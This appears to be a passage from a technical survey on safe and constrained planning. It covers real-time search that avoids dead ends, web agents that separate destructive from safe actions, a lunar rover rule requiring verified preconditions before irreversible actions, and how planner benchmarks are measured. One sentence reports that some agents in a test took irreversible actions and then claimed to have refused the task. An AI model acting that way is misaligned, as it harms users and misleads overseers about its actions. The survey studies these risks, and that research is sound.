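| Deletes parts of the problem | Yes, until a check against the original problem | Yes |
| Writes the safety limit | Yes, even after the final check | Yes |

The table assumes that the model of the world is correct and that the final check uses its actual costs. On small problems, the builder can test for both errors by listing every plan and comparing the results with and without the language model. The comparison needs a limit that a person wrote independently, because a plan that breaks the intended limit can pass every check against a mistranslated version.

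## Acting before the search is finished

On the map without ice, a search with a low damage bound at the quarry reaches the last road before finding that the quarry route is over budget. The vehicle is still at the depot, so the optimistic estimate wastes only one expansion, and the search switches to the ridge. But if the vehicle had followed that estimate and driven to the quarry while the search was running, it could no longer stay within budget, because the map has no road back.

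This can happen to an agent that has to move while it plans, or to one that has no model of its actions' effects and searches by trying them in the world.

### Planning with a limited look-ahead

The idea of acting before the search is complete goes back at least to Korf's real-time A* of 1990, according to *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (2023). In real-time search, the planner must choose the next action within a fixed time, usually long before it has found a complete route. Cserna, Doyle and colleagues (2018), in *Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search*, start from an algorithm called LSS-LRTA*, which repeats four steps:

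1. Run A* from the agent's current state for a fixed number of expansions.
2. Pick the unexpanded state with the lowest g + h.
3. Update h for the expanded states, using the estimates at the edge of the searched area.
4. Move the agent to the chosen state.

The third step keeps the agent from looping forever, because the estimates along a loop rise until another route looks better. If there are finitely many states and the agent can reach a goal from all of them, it eventually reaches one. If there are dead ends, it may enter one before it reaches a goal, since the second step doesn't check whether the agent can get any further.

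One of the two test problems, racetrack, shows how this happens. A vehicle on a grid can change its speed by at most 1 in each direction per step. Suppose it is moving at speed 4 along a narrow straight with 14 free cells before a wall, and the planner looks two steps ahead. Accelerating to 5 and then 6 covers 11 free cells, so the plan looks good. But after the first step, the vehicle has 9 free cells left and needs 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 to stop. The crash is already unavoidable, although the search has not reached the wall.

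The heuristic makes this worse. It estimates the remaining time admissibly, by dividing the distance to the goal by an estimate of the highest achievable speed. Cserna and colleagues call it "inherently dangerous" because it favours states closer to the goal, which the vehicle reaches by driving fast.

In the other problem, traffic, an agent crosses a 50-by-50 grid among moving obstacles. Each cell has a 50 percent chance of being an obstacle's starting position and a 10 percent chance of being a bunker, which obstacles cannot enter. The tests used 100 such grids, and 25 starting positions on each of three racetrack maps. LSS-LRTA* collided more often when it had less time to plan, but even 1,000 expansions per action did not keep it safe in either problem.

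### Proving a way back to safety

SafeRTS, the algorithm that Cserna and colleagues propose, requires its user to supply a test that identifies some states as safe, meaning that a goal is probably reachable from them, and an estimate of the number of steps to the nearest safe state. In traffic, the test identifies states where the agent is in a bunker. In racetrack, it identifies states where the vehicle is stationary, and the estimate for a moving vehicle is the larger of its speeds in the two directions, since it can brake by 1 per step.

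The planner divides its expansions between searching toward the goal and proving states safe. It first makes ten expansions in the usual A* order. Then it takes the most promising unexpanded state and spends up to ten expansions looking for a route from there to a safe state. If it finds one, the promising state and every state on the way to it are proven safe, and the next round again gets ten expansions for each task. If it fails, it doubles both limits, which allows more time for difficult proofs without spending all of it on a state that may be a dead end.

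When time runs out, the planner looks for the most promising unexpanded state whose path includes a state proven safe, and moves the agent to the last proven-safe state on that path. If there is none, the agent stays where it is, provided it can. On the straight with 14 free cells, the planner would find no way to stop from speed 5. Holding speed 4 leaves 10 free cells, and the vehicle needs only 6 to stop, so the planner can prove this step safe.

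The estimate of the distance to safety is also optimistic, because it ignores obstacles. This is harmless, since the estimate only guides the search for a braking route. Finding the route is what proves that the agent can reach safety, and the route then serves the same purpose as the fallback that an interrupted planner keeps ready.

Cserna and colleagues prove that SafeRTS always keeps the agent safe and eventually reaches a goal, under these conditions:

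- The number of states is finite, and every action costs at least some fixed positive amount.
- The heuristic is admissible and consistent.
- The start and the goal are safe states, and a goal is reachable from every safe state.
- The agent can stay put in any safe state.

They also assume that the outcome of each action is certain and that the agent can fully observe its state. Racetrack meets the conditions, but Traffic does not, because the agent often starts outside a bunker and obstacles might trap it inside one forever. SafeRTS was still the only real-time method to reach the goal in every test of both problems. The tested version chose its destination by a slight variant of the rule in the proof, because the variant performed a little better.

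A simpler variant ran LSS-LRTA* and noted any safe states it happened to generate, without actively trying to prove safety. It had fewer failures than the original but still could not protect the agent reliably.

Cserna and colleagues show that no algorithm can keep an agent safe in every problem. They consider a fork in a road where one branch leads to the only goal, the other leads to a dead end, and the two look identical for one step more than the planner can examine. Whichever branch an algorithm picks, that branch is the dead end on some map.

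SafeRTS also wastes some effort by attempting proofs before it has finished exploring. A state at the edge of the search early in a round may be well inside the searched area by the end, and a proof for a later state on the same path also covers the earlier one. Cserna, Gall and Ruml (2019), in *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search*, therefore finish exploring before attempting any proofs. They show that proving the same states safe takes no more expansions this way. Their framework, RTFS, also stores proven dead ends, but this saved only 0.5 to 2.5 percent of expansions.

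They tested it on a new problem, Airspace, in which an aircraft's speed equals its altitude. The two lowest levels are always safe, and above them each cell has a 5 percent chance of containing an obstacle. Flying higher is faster, but proving safety takes more work:

| Altitude | States from which the aircraft can get back to safety | Average length of a proof, in steps | Average expansions for a successful proof |
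|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89% | 6 | 7 |
| 10 | 70% | 14 | 18 |
| 15 | 35% | 25 | 45 |
| 19 | 6% | 32 | 68 |

Both SafeRTS and RTFS avoided every dead end in these tests, so the improvement is in speed. RTFS flew faster in Airspace. On the racetrack, it drove faster but took longer to reach the goal when look-aheads were short or medium, and the results in traffic were inconclusive. In Airspace, the aircraft can fly high only if the planner can prove that it can come down again. In a variant of that domain, the average speed doubled when the planner spent only 10 percent of its time on exploration and the rest on proofs, and also used a slightly greedier search order.

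Neither algorithm has a damage budget, but a builder could adapt them by adding the damage so far to the state. A state would then count as safe if the planner has a checked plan from there that fits the remaining budget. The depot counts as safe because the ridge route does only 2 units of damage. The quarry does not, so the vehicle would not drive there based only on a lower bound.

### Searching on live websites

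An agent that uses a web browser often has no model that predicts what a click will do. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024) describes a search in which the agent tries actions on the website to see their results. To return to an earlier page, it resets the website and repeats the actions that led there. This works on a test site but can't undo an order already placed with a real shop, and the paper acknowledges that real use would require excluding destructive actions. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) instead uses a language model to predict the result of each action beforehand. The agent can then compare actions before taking one, but the safety of the search depends on the predictions.

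*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) keeps the search on the live site and distinguishes safe actions from destructive ones. Safe actions, such as scrolling or opening another page, change only what the browser displays, while destructive ones, such as submitting a form or deleting an item, change stored data. A language model proposes up to three actions for each page. Another call to the model scores these actions, without carrying them out, by how far they would advance a checklist of subgoals.

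WebOperator ranks actions by type as well as by score. It generally tries safe actions before destructive ones. When its list of untried actions gets too long, it keeps only the destructive action with the highest score. After carrying out a destructive action, it starts a new search tree from the current page and does not try to undo the action or return to any earlier page.

WebOperator uses two simple rules to identify destructive actions. Before acting, it flags most button clicks and any use of the Enter key to submit text, with exceptions for labels such as "back" or "search". After acting, it inspects the browser's network traffic. It treats a request that only fetches data as harmless and one that sends or deletes data as confirmation that the action was destructive. The second rule confirmed about 37 percent of the flagged actions, which shows how often the first rule raises false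 alarms but not how many destructive actions it misses. For example, the first rule would miss a link that deletes something, and the second would detect the deletion only after it had happened.

Returning to an earlier page is also risky because the site may have changed, and the same click may now do something else. WebOperator opens a second browser tab, loads the nearest page it can reach directly by URL, and repeats the remaining steps there. At each step, it compares the area around the next button or field with a stored copy. If they differ, it closes the tab and tries another branch.

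Dihan and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they describe this as a reliable backup for destructive actions that the first rule misses. Using a second tab protects the page in the first one, but both tabs communicate with the same website, so repeating an order in the second tab places another real order. The comparison can prevent some repetitions, but it can't reverse the original action.

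With GPT-4o as its language model and a limit of 20 steps, WebOperator completed 54.6 percent of the 812 tasks in WebArena, a set of simulated websites. The 2024 tree search had completed 19.2 percent with the same model. On 129 tasks from WebVoyager, which uses real websites, WebOperator completed 63.6 percent, compared with 48.8 percent for an agent called AgentOccam.

An experiment on 155 of the WebArena tasks added the components one at a time:

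| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Several proposed actions, no tree search | 54.8% |
| With basic tree search | 51.6% |
| With handling of destructive actions and direct page loading | 51.6% |
| With ranking by action type and context | 58.7% |
| With checks in a second tab | 60.0% |

Basic tree search made the agent slightly worse, and handling destructive actions did not change the overall score. The last step amounts to two more tasks, which could easily be chance.

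These figures measure task completion rather than safety, and Dihan and colleagues report no count of unintended changes. An agent could delete the wrong item on one branch, complete the task on another, and still be scored as successful if the evaluation did not check for the deletion. The main benefit of handling destructive actions may therefore have gone unmeasured, so the unchanged score in the third row doesn't show that the handling was useless.

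The order of actions matters even for agents that don't use a search tree. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents recognise when not to act, gives the example of a traveller who wants to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. The agent should check that such a seat is available before cancelling. Some agents in the test took irreversible actions first and then claimed to have refused the task.

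### Acting on assumptions only when the action is reversible

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) turn this precaution into a rule in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*. They simulate a rover that repairs equipment and delivers cargo at an unoccupied lunar base. The inventory records may be wrong, and a language model proposes the rover's actions. Two of these actions are irreversible. Removing a module from a unit that is still powered ruins the connector, and cargo locks in place at its destination when the rover hands it over.

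The AKR method records each relevant fact as true, false or undecided, and only measurements can change this record. A reversible action may go ahead unless one of its preconditions is known to be false, whereas an irreversible action needs every precondition to be known true. To fetch a spare part, the rover can drive to the recorded shelf and try to pick up the part. If the shelf is empty, the rover has lost only time. Before it hands over cargo, it must verify that it has the right item and that the destination is free.

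When a precondition of an irreversible action is undecided, AKR finds the lowest-cost set of measurements that would settle it in time. Reading a serial plate takes about 6 seconds. Permission from Earth, which the rover needs before removing a module from a powered unit, takes about 309 seconds and must arrive before Earth sets. If no measurements can settle the question in time, the rover stops and reports which action it could not take.

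Huang and colleagues prove that AKR never carries out an irreversible action with a false precondition, whatever the planner proposes and however wrong the inventory is. The theorem requires that:

- the facts AKR trusts at the start are true;
- each action changes only what its description lists, and measurements change nothing;
- any fact that can change by itself is read just before each action and stays the same until the action begins;
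- every measurement that gives a definite answer is right.

The proof is that AKR's record starts out correct and only correct measurements, not the planner's claims, can change it, so any precondition recorded as true is true. However, the theorem covers only the listed preconditions. If nobody had listed "the destination is free", the rover could drop its cargo onto an occupied stand without contradicting the theorem.

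The experiments compared AKR with two uniform rules. One, modelled on a planner called K-replanner, demands verified preconditions for every action. The other follows FF-Replan and accepts any action whose preconditions are not known to be false. A hazardous action is an irreversible one that the rover starts while a precondition is false. The hazard rates come from simplified random trials in which the share of deliberately corrupted plans varied from none to all, and the times from 27 detailed simulated runs per rule:

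| Rule | Reversible actions | Irreversible actions | Trials with a hazardous action | Median mission time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-replanner | Known true | Known true | 0 | 1,098 s |
| FF-Replan | Not known false | Not known false | 7.4–8.3% | 801 s |
| AKR | Not known false | Known true | 0 | 991 s |

AKR took no hazardous actions in 21,000 trials with correct observations, even when every inventory entry was false. FF-Replan's rate of hazardous trials barely depended on the corrupted plans. When Huang and colleagues replayed all 2,033 hazardous FF-Replan trials, they traced none of the false preconditions to a corrupted plan. Most of these preconditions had never been checked. Even the uncorrupted plans rarely included a measurement before an irreversible action, because FF-Replan did not require one.

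Requiring proof before every action can also leave the rover stuck. Under the K-replanner rule, a rover holding an item could not put it down until it had verified that a stand was free, but it needed an empty gripper to read the stand's plate. AKR lets the rover try to put the item down without that proof, because the action counts as reversible.

The detailed runs used a language model as the planner. In 58 runs with AKR, the planner proposed an irreversible action with an undecided precondition 19 times, and the experimenters inserted four more such proposals. AKR blocked all 23 proposals. The FF-Replan rule allowed all 21 such proposals that arose in its 36 runs, 8 of which were hazardous.

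The theorem does not hold when observations are wrong, because AKR can then record a false precondition as true. With observation errors of 0.1 to 2 percent, no hazardous action occurred in 5,000 trials. Hazardous actions occurred in 2 of 1,000 trials with errors of 5 percent, and in 4 of 1,000 with errors of 10 percent. The simulated rover's sensors were wrong 0.72 percent of the time, which is within the range that produced no hazardous actions. For readings of what the gripper held, the rate was 4.7 percent, close to the level at which hazardous actions appeared, although this comes from only 64 readings. Errors in the trials were also assumed to be independent, whereas shadows from the low sun at the lunar pole could cause several wrong readings at once.

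### How far reversibility can be known in advance

AKR classifies actions by their intended effects, so picking up and placing items count as reversible because the rover can normally put an item back. In five of its 58 runs, an item ended up off any support, where the rover could not retrieve it. Driving usually counts as reversible too, but in 2009 the Mars rover Spirit broke through a surface crust and never got free.

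A reversible action can also use up a safety budget. When the vehicle slides back from the icy ridge, it returns to the depot with another unit of damage. Optimism about reversible actions is harmless only if failed attempts waste nothing but time, or if the planner counts their damage against the budget.

In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) therefore ask how much it costs to undo an action. In their example, an agent shops online, and every action costs 1 except returning an item, which costs 10. If the agent places an order and the item ships, getting back to a full cart means returning the item, searching again and adding it to the cart, which costs 12 in total. But the item may sell out before the agent can add it, which forces another search. This can happen any number of times, so the cost has no upper limit, even though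 the agent eventually succeeds.

As with damage, a lower bound on the cost of recovery can rule recovery out but can't guarantee it. To treat an action as safely reversible, the planner needs an upper bound on that cost that covers every outcome.

A planner with a complete model can calculate such bounds before acting, but real software rarely comes with one. *Revisable by Design* (2026) assigns each action a reversibility class and treats the share of reversible actions in a task as known from the agent's tools before the task starts. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, find that knowing the tool is often not enough to tell whether an action can be reversed. Exact recovery requires that someone saved the earlier state, that the agent has permission to restore it, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. In their tests, restoring a file from a saved copy erased a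 colleague's later edits, and a standard way of undoing a commit in Git, a version-tracking system, failed to restore everything when the commit completed a merge.

People may also disagree about the labels. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools, and Sufi then rated 148 of them with help from an AI system. Only 75 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more cautious. This suggests that a single label per tool is a weak basis for a safety guarantee, although it was not an independent test of accuracy.

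Labels are still useful as a default if unknown actions count as irreversible, as they do in this scheme, but they lead to interruptions. When Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, the agent would have had to ask for approval about 1.6 times per run. When reversing an action depends on a backup or an undo function, a planner could treat recovery as another precondition and check just before acting that the backup exists and the agent can restore it.

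## Testing a planner: what constrained planning benchmarks measure

Researchers usually test constrained planners by measuring how many problems each one solves within a time limit and how long the runs take. These figures show how much computing time an estimate saves or wastes. They reveal little about safety, because a planner like i-dual, when it finishes, returns only policies that meet the budget, and a run that hits the time limit counts as unsolved no matter how dangerous its current policy is.

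### The i-dual tests

Trevizan and colleagues tested i-dual on three kinds of problem:

- **Search and rescue:** A vehicle on a grid has to bring one survivor to safety as fast as possible. It knows where one survivor is, and there may be others at unsearched locations. Driving faster uses more fuel, and the budget limits expected fuel use.
- **Elevators:** Elevators in a 20-storey building have to deliver their passengers with as few movements as possible, although some passengers have not called yet. Each passenger has one budget for expected waiting time and another for expected travel time, so three passengers mean six budgets.
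- **Exploding blocks:** The planner has to rearrange blocks that can explode and destroy other blocks or the table. The budget limits the expected number of exploded blocks.

Each planner had 30 minutes of processor time and 4 gigabytes of memory per problem. For the first two domains, each setting had 30 random problems. For exploding blocks, each problem had 30 runs with different random seeds.

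The baseline for i-dual was the full linear program, which includes every reachable state. On the exploding-blocks problem p01, the full program visited 342,650 states and took 849 seconds on average. With admissible heuristics, i-dual visited 3,466 states, about 1 percent as many, and took 10 seconds.

With one elevator, the full program did better than i-dual. These problems have fewer than 40,000 reachable states, so a planner gains little by leaving some out. With six passengers, the full program solved all 30 problems, while i-dual solved none when it used LM-cut, a strong but slow admissible heuristic, to estimate the number of movements.

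For exploding blocks, Trevizan and colleagues set each budget to the smallest value, to two decimal places, that any policy could meet, so these budgets are not safety standards. On p01 the budget is 0.10, which allows an explosion in up to 10 percent of runs. On p03 it is 0.91, which allows an explosion in up to 91 percent of runs.

### What the constraint bound contributes

In some elevator tests, i-dual used LM-cut for the number of movements and either h-max or zero as the lower bound for waiting and travel times. H-max is a quick estimate based on the single remaining condition with the highest estimated cost. With two elevators, two waiting passengers and one who had yet to call, switching from h-max to zero raised the average number of visited states from 9,240 to 10,748, but i-dual solved 16 problems instead of 13.

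The two versions solved different numbers of problems in only five of the 24 settings:

| Elevators | Passengers waiting | Passengers yet to call | Solved with h-max | Solved with zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 17 | 14 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 19 | 15 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 25 | 26 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 16 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 11 |

Across all 24 settings, each version solved 234 of 720 problems. The informed bound helped with one elevator, where it also cut run times by up to 15 percent, but the zero bound did slightly better with two.

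The time needed to calculate h-max does not explain this, because when i-dual used h-max for every cost in the setting with 13 and 16 solved problems, all its heuristic calculations together took 2.3 percent of the run time. More likely, the budgets rarely mattered with two elevators. In a later set of such problems, Schmalz and Trevizan found that over 90 percent had trivial constraints, meaning that the best policy without any budget already met every budget. A constraint bound can do little useful pruning in those problems. The original problems may have been different, though, and a gap of one to three problems out of 30 could be chance.

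Visiting fewer states does not always save time. *Two Communities, One Problem* (2026), which compares search methods for project scheduling, reports that stronger bounds greatly reduced the number of generated states but took so long to calculate that fewer runs finished with a proof of optimality. Those bounds were on the objective, not on a safety cost.

### What overestimating gains

Trevizan and colleagues also tried h-add, which adds up the costs of achieving each condition separately. It can overestimate because one action may help achieve several conditions. With h-add for every cost, i-dual solved 595 of the 720 elevator problems. These included many with three elevators, where the full program and every admissible version solved none.

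Nearly all of this gain came from overestimating the primary cost. With h-add for movements and zero for waiting and travel times, i-dual solved 588 problems. Also overestimating the constraint costs solved only seven more and removed the guarantee of finding a feasible policy. For an agent that minimizes travel time subject to a limit on damage, a builder who needs speed can therefore overestimate travel time and keep a true lower bound on damage.

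The published tables do not show how much worse the resulting policies were. They also do not distinguish problems where the planner ran out of time from those where an overestimate ruled out every feasible policy.

### CARL: replacing budgets with prices

CARL, the 2025 algorithm of Schmalz and Trevizan, replaces a problem with budgets by a series of problems without them:

1. Set a price λ for each constraint cost, starting at zero, and add λ times that cost to the primary cost of every action.
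2. Find the best policy for these combined costs with a fast search method for unconstrained problems.
3. Compare the policy's expected constraint costs with the budgets. A cost over budget is a reason to raise its price, and one under budget is a reason to lower it.
4. Repeat until the prices give the highest possible value of L, the lowest penalised cost that any policy can achieve.
5. Find all the policies that tie at these prices, and solve a set of equations for a mixture that meets the budgets.

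On the icy map with a budget of 5, the two routes tie at λ = 1, as in Hong and Williams's planner. Because λ is positive, the mixture of the two routes must use the whole budget, which gives the same policy as i-dual. The equations use the model's actual constraint costs, so a low heuristic estimate cannot make an over-budget policy appear to be within budget.

With several budgets, CARL adjusts one penalty at a time and can get stuck. Suppose there are two budgets of 1 unit each and three routes to the goal. A slow route takes 10 minutes and uses 1 unit of each budget. Two fast routes take 1 minute, but each uses 11 units of one budget and none of the other. With both penalties at zero, L is 1. Raising only one penalty favors the fast route that uses none of that budget, so L falls. Raising both penalties to 2 increases L to 10 and makes the slow route the best policy. CARL can detect that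 it is stuck and switch to a slower method that adjusts all the penalties together. In the tests, this happened only on some problems with one elevator.

Schmalz and Trevizan tested CARL on the three i-dual domains, plus triangle tireworld and a problem about a faulty printer, with the same limits on time and memory. CARL solved 1,264 of 1,290 instances, compared with 808 for the earlier methods. i-dual with admissible heuristics had failed to solve one exploding-blocks problem, p06, even when Trevizan and colleagues allowed two hours. CARL solved it in all 30 runs, in 92 seconds on average with its faster heuristic. CARL did worse on problems with one elevator and four passengers, solving 22 of 30, while i-dual with LM-cut solved all 30.

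CARL needed to solve only 6.7 unconstrained problems on average, partly because few budgets ended with a positive price. In triangle tireworld, the best prices were zero for almost every problem, so the budgets in those problems did not raise the cost of the best policy.

### Changing the budget

The printer problem shows how the choice of budget can decide which planner wins. The planner has to print four pages on a machine with three unreliable components, each of which can jam. One budget limits component failures, and another limits how often the planner may use a particular component. In the results below, the second budget was 1. i²-dual is a successor of i-dual whose estimates take the budgets into account:

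| Failure budget | CARL: solved | CARL: average seconds | i²-dual: solved | i²-dual: average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 30 | 271 | 30 | 43 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 863 | 30 | 65 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 564 | 3 | 802 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 255 | 0 | – |
| 0.8 | 30 | 267 | 0 | – |
| 1.0 | 30 | 226 | 0 | – |

i²-dual prunes much of the search when the failure budget is tight and little when it is loose. CARL's heuristic ignores the budgets, so it gives poor guidance when they are tight. A benchmark with a single failure budget of 0.2 would favour i²-dual, and one with 0.6 would favour CARL.

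CARL is slowest in the middle of the range. *A New Look at the Easy-Hard-Easy Pattern of Combinatorial Search Difficulty* describes a similar pattern in other search problems, where the hardest cases lie near the point where half of the problems have a solution. Planning benchmarks often leave out problems that have no solution. Trevizan and colleagues replaced every search-and-rescue or elevator problem that turned out infeasible, so their results do not show how quickly a planner can recognise that no policy meets the limit.

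Even a small change in the budget can greatly affect a planner's run time. In their 2024 tests of deterministic policies, Schmalz and Trevizan raised the budget on one exploding-blocks problem from 0.17 to 0.20. The average run time fell from 839 seconds to 0.2 for Hong and Williams's two-stage algorithm, and from 17 seconds to 1.6 for the faster version of i²-dual-det. On 4-by-4 search-and-rescue grids, halving the fuel budget cut the number of problems this version of i²-dual-det solved from 25 to 1, while the two-stage algorithm solved 26 with either budget.

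Benchmarks on road maps vary the budget systematically. Ahmadi, Raith and Jalili (2025), in *Resource Constrained Pathfinding with A*, and Negative Weights*, define the tightness of a budget B as

δ = (B − lowest possible use) / (use on the best unconstrained route − lowest possible use).

On the map without ice, the lowest possible damage is 2 units and the fastest route does 6, so a budget of 5 has a δ of 75 percent. When δ is 100 percent, the fastest route is within budget, so the constraint is trivial. When δ is below 0, no route is feasible.

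The evaluation of NWRCA* used 400 problems, with five levels of δ between 10 and 90 percent, on maps with up to a million junctions. NWRCA* was much faster than the competing algorithms, but the results table combines all five levels. On the largest map with three budgets, it solved 72 of 100 problems within an hour each, and the table does not show whether the other 28 had tight or loose budgets.

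Results for each budget level are more informative. In 2024, Ahmadi and colleagues tested a search from both ends of the route with its initial step switched off. That step uses lower bounds to remove every junction that no feasible route can pass through. Without it, the search took more than twice as long on average at 10 and 30 percent, and the slowdown was smaller with looser budgets. *Enhanced Methods for the Weight Constrained Shortest Path Problem* (2022) reports a similar effect on 2,000 problems with a single budget. One algorithm normally calculates its bounds on the constraint cost before those on the primary cost. Reversing this order made it up to six times slower at the 10 percent budget level but improved its performance by 60 percent on average at the 80 percent level.

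A newer benchmark for learning agents, *CRAX* (2026), also has an adjustable safety limit, which a tester can tighten to make a task harder. The costs include collisions, speeding and leaving a permitted area.

### What coverage and run time leave out

Average run times can make a weak planner look fast if they cover only the problems it solved. With two elevators, three waiting passengers and one who had yet to call an elevator, i-dual using h-max for every cost averaged 526 seconds, while the full linear program averaged 968 seconds. But i-dual solved only two of the 30 problems, and the full program solved nine. Ahmadi and colleagues avoid this by counting each unsolved problem as one hour, although the average then depends on the time limit.

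Neither measure shows how often the agent would break the limit in use, or by how much. Tests of learning agents more often include this information. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) gives the share of runs that exceed the budget and the share that exceed four times the budget. It also reports that three standard methods met a budget of 25 on the easiest level of a simulated driving task. On the next level, every training run exceeded the budget, with average costs between 45 and 133 depending on the method.

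These costs still don't show which method is safest, because none of the agents completed even one stage of the route. A vehicle can avoid doing damage by never leaving the depot, so a tester has to report violations together with task completion.

### A proposed test procedure

The following procedure is a proposal and does not come from any of the papers above. It measures the errors that coverage misses, on problems small enough to solve exactly:

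1. Choose several budgets for each problem, including one that is trivial, one that is barely feasible and one that is infeasible.
2. Calculate the true lowest remaining constraint cost from every state. Under a hard budget, this identifies most unsafe branches. With several budgets, list the possible completions as well, because each budget may be achievable separately but not together.
3. Log the share of expansions that fall in unsafe branches.
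4. Stop the planner at several times, such as 1 second, 10 seconds and 10 minutes. Evaluate the plan in hand with the model's actual costs, and record whether it exceeds the limit and whether it reaches the goal.
5. Compare the average error of the estimate over all branches with its average error over the branches that the search chose to expand.
6. Check every branch that the planner dropped because of its constraint cost, and count those that had a feasible completion.
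7. Repeat the test with the constraint estimate set to zero and then to its exact value. The results show how much pruning the current estimate achieves and how much a better one could add.

Under an expected budget, the third step needs a different definition, because a route that exceeds the budget can be part of a feasible policy. The tester can instead count expansions made while every completion of the current policy is over budget. This count overstates the waste because it includes expansions such as i-dual's expansion of the quarry on the icy map.

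If a policy is too large to evaluate exactly, the tester can simulate it, but 30 runs are too few for most safety limits. A policy with a 5 percent risk gets through 30 runs without a violation about 21 percent of the time. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the risk is below 1 percent takes about 300 runs without a violation.

The numbers in the next table are invented. Planner A prunes with a true lower bound, and planner B prunes with a learned estimate. Both check a finished plan before reporting a problem as solved, and all 30 problems have a feasible plan:

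| Measure (invented numbers) | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved in 30 minutes | 27 | 28 |
| Problems wrongly reported as infeasible | 0 | 2 |
| Expansions in unsafe branches | 40% | 15% |
| Plans in hand over the limit after 10 seconds | 12 | 7 |
| Plans in hand over the limit after 30 minutes | 2 | 0 |
| Average underestimate, all branches | 3.0 units | 0.1 units |
| Average underestimate, expanded branches | 4.5 units | 1.8 units |
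| Safe branches wrongly dropped | 0% | 4% |

Planner B has higher coverage and wastes fewer expansions, but it reports two solvable problems as infeasible. More time would not help, because it has already dropped the safe branches. Planner A could still solve its three remaining problems with more time, but its unfinished plans are unsafe to act on until then, since two of the three exceed the limit. B's estimate looks almost unbiased over all branches but is 1.8 units too low on the branches the search expands, an example of the optimizer's curse.

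All of these measurements treat the planner's model as correct. To test what happens when the model is wrong, a tester can increase the damage on some roads in a copy of the map that the planner doesn't see, then evaluate the planner's finished plans on that copy.
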